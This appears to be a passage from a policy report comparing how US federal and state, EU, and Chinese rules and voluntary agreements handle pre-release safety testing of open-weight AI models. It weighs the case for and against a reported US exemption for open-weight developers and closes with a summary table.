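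Chinese developers are outside the framework too, but CAISI tests their models under its separate instructions to evaluate Chinese AI. As a result, CAISI has published more about the cyber abilities of Z.ai's and Moonshot's models than about those of any American open-weight developer's models. An American company such as Reflection AI gets neither the review before release nor the routine test afterwards.

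### The case for the exemption

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China. Supporters of open models have argued for the exemption in more detail.

The review is voluntary, but Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered it risky to skip, especially if a safety problem emerged later. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that take part may also face probing questions about their models' design and training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have staff to answer them, but a developer with 40 engineers and no government-relations office would have to take people off the model itself.

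Developers could also lose customers because of the delay. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so a 30-day review would take up about half the time between those releases. If American open-weight developers waited while Chinese ones did not, some customers would build their products on Chinese models and might not switch back. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership, and that the United States should lead in building it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary rules fall disproportionately on open models because the rules treat safeguards inside the model as the main defence against misuse.

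The remaining argument is that officials should spend their limited testing time elsewhere because, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, open models do not yet match the best American closed models.

### The case against it

The framework covers only models with leading cyber abilities, so most open-weight models would be excluded even without the exemption. The exemption matters only for open-weight models that do have those abilities, which officials would have most reason to see early because nobody can withdraw the weights after release if they turn out to be dangerous. Özcan and colleagues instead recommend that developers open their more capable models only after there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

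The argument from burden is also weaker here than against a compulsory test, because a small developer that found the review too demanding could decline it. The exemption has some value in sparing such a developer informal pressure to take part, but it may also deny the review to developers that want it. A company with no security specialists might want a free test by the NSA, since it would otherwise have to pay an outside evaluator or go without.

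Competition with China is a better reason, because even a voluntary delay puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't delay too. But the disadvantage is smaller for a company that keeps selling its hosted model during the review, as Z.ai did during its own delay. The order's sequence of government first, trusted partners second and everyone else last would suit that kind of release well.

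On balance, the exemption is reasonable for ordinary open-weight models, where it changes nothing, but hard to defend for one of the most capable. The government could have kept most of the benefit with a narrower exemption, such as a ten-day review for open-weight developers that ended automatically if officials raised no objection.

### A framework that smaller developers have not seen

Smaller developers would find it hard to argue for different terms in the framework, because few of them appear to have read the current ones. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It previewed the document with a selected group of technology companies in August. Citing the news outlet Semafor, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source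 developers were largely left out of those conversations.

In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. In Stan's summary, the signatories argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework.

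Keeping the NSA's cyber tests secret is reasonable, because developers could train on published tests and attackers could study them. Publishing the rules on who may apply, how long a review lasts and what officials do with the results would not help attackers. A developer that plans to switch between open and closed releases needs to know when the framework would start to apply. It can't work this out from the classified tests either, so it would have to ask.

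The terms do not appear to have changed since August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the document was still unpublished, and Conner said the same on 13 October. Conner also lists questions that the secrecy leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI tests leading American models, so if the framework does restrict sharing, even large developers could lose one of their two main government testers.

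### The September accord

Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Unlike the August framework, the accord has a public text and covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyber security. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and Nvidia have published open-weight models, and Mascellino mentions no exemption for them.

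Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the above

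The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to possible laws later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

A smaller developer could copy the accord without signing it, but would often lack the in-house risk expertise that the first two layers require. It can buy only the third layer, the audit. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, not what its model can do in biology, so a company with good procedures could pass without having a virologist.

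### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a specialist assessment of an open-weight model. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, except for models with systemic risk. It applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, even for free, but would be difficult to enforce against a company with no European office.

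The threshold leaves out some models that specialists would want to test. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At a plausible rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Reflection's Beam is more likely to be above it. One stage of its training took about 7 million hours on much faster chips, and at 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip, that stage alone would come to about 2.5 × 10²⁵. These rough estimates suggest that some current open-weight models are above the threshold and others are below it.

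The EU published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess risks that include cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but these signatories also commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own staff. The Code makes two exceptions, both important for smaller developers.

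One exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risk the developer has already shown to be acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no other differences expected to increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is easier with its own earlier model than with a competitor's. This formalises the argument that a model no more capable than an assessed one adds little risk. The exception would save a small developer much work on a minor update, but it would not have applied to GLM-5.3's cyber risk, because that model more than doubled its predecessor's score for building attacks.

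The exception depends on accurate benchmark scores. The Japanese institute's first ExploitBench scores were faulty and put GLM-5.3 well below GLM-5.2. A developer that accepted them could have concluded in good faith that the new model was safer and skipped the outside evaluation.

The other exception is for a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call for applications that stays open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without one, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception might apply often in biology, where few evaluators exist. The exception is fair to a developer that has tried, but it means no outside specialist examines the model, and a developer that didn't want an evaluator could write a call that few would answer.

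Small and medium-sized signatories of the Code can ask the Commission's AI Office for support with outside evaluation, but the Code does not guarantee that the office will supply an evaluator or pay for one. Even with an outside evaluation, signatories must have qualified people carry out their own, so a signatory with no specialists needs to find help for both.

Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no published biology or cyber tests for Mistral Large 3. Mistral hasn't necessarily broken its commitment, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. European officials may know much more about some open-weight models than the people who download them.

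### State laws and proposals in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is higher than the EU's and about 30 times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120b. All developers covered by the Act must publish basic information about a new model when they release it, including when they release its weights. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These large developers must state how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any.

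A smaller developer could easily fall outside the stricter duties. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would not have counted as a large developer the following year even if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold. The Act excludes universities that do research.

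These revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, as intended, but revenue is a poor measure of the harm a model could do if misused. A company that gives away its best model may earn little from it. Extending California's requirement to report on outside evaluators to smaller developers would still add little work, since a developer that had used none could say so in one sentence.

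Proposals in Congress have ranged from transparency rules to compulsory tests. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which outlines security testing for frontier models. AI Frontiers describes repeated bipartisan proposals that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and argues that the proposals would make it a crime to upload or even download other frontier models.

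OpenAI has called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, in The Decoder, suggests that the company has business reasons as well as safety ones, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms and could lead to restrictions on cheap Chinese open models. Both motives are plausible. A law could reduce the advantage to large firms by having the government pay for the tests and by basing the threshold for testing on a model's abilities instead of its developer's revenue.

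### What China requires

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models, but they focus on harms other than biological and cyber risks. Özcan and colleagues say the measures mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on the particular problems of advanced AI. Before launch, providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

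The duty applies to developers that offer a service to the public in China. Z.ai, for example, sells access to its models and has to comply for that service, but a laboratory that only publishes weights for researchers may not have to. A chatbot could also do well in an official assessment because it avoids banned political topics, which would be little evidence of whether its weights could help someone make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks.

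### Agreements with government institutes

A developer can also make its own agreement with an institute. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to the Verge story. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for making the results public.

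All five are large companies, and most already publish their own assessments. It makes sense for the institutes to start with them because they build the most capable models, but this means the developers with the most specialists also get the most government help. A smaller developer could ask for an agreement too. A formal agreement isn't always necessary, since CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, and there is no public sign that its developer, Moonshot, had an agreement with either. Özcan and colleagues found no UK law aimed specifically at open-weight models as of July 2025.

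Publicly funded developers can also approach government laboratories in their own country, as the Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5 did. The table below leaves out any agreements between local developers and the institutes in Canada, France, South Korea, Japan and Singapore.

| Developer | Government test before release | Legal duty to assess biological or cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| American company with a leading closed model | Voluntary cyber review under the August framework, and CAISI tests for companies with agreements | EU duties above 10²⁵ operations, and a published account of its assessments under California's law if it is large enough |
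| American company with an open-weight model | Reportedly exempt from the cyber review, but could seek an agreement with CAISI | Same as for a closed model |
| Chinese company with an open-weight model | No known programme for biology or cyber, though CAISI and UK AISI may test a hosted version on their own initiative | EU duties if it offers the model there, while China's own rules focus on content |
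| European company with an open-weight model | No guaranteed test, but a small signatory to the EU's Code can ask the AI Office for support | EU duties above 10²⁵ operations, with outside evaluation if it has signed the Code and neither exception applies |
| University or public laboratory with a model below the thresholds | No guaranteed test, but it can approach a national laboratory, as the Swiss team did | Usually none under the EU or state laws described here |
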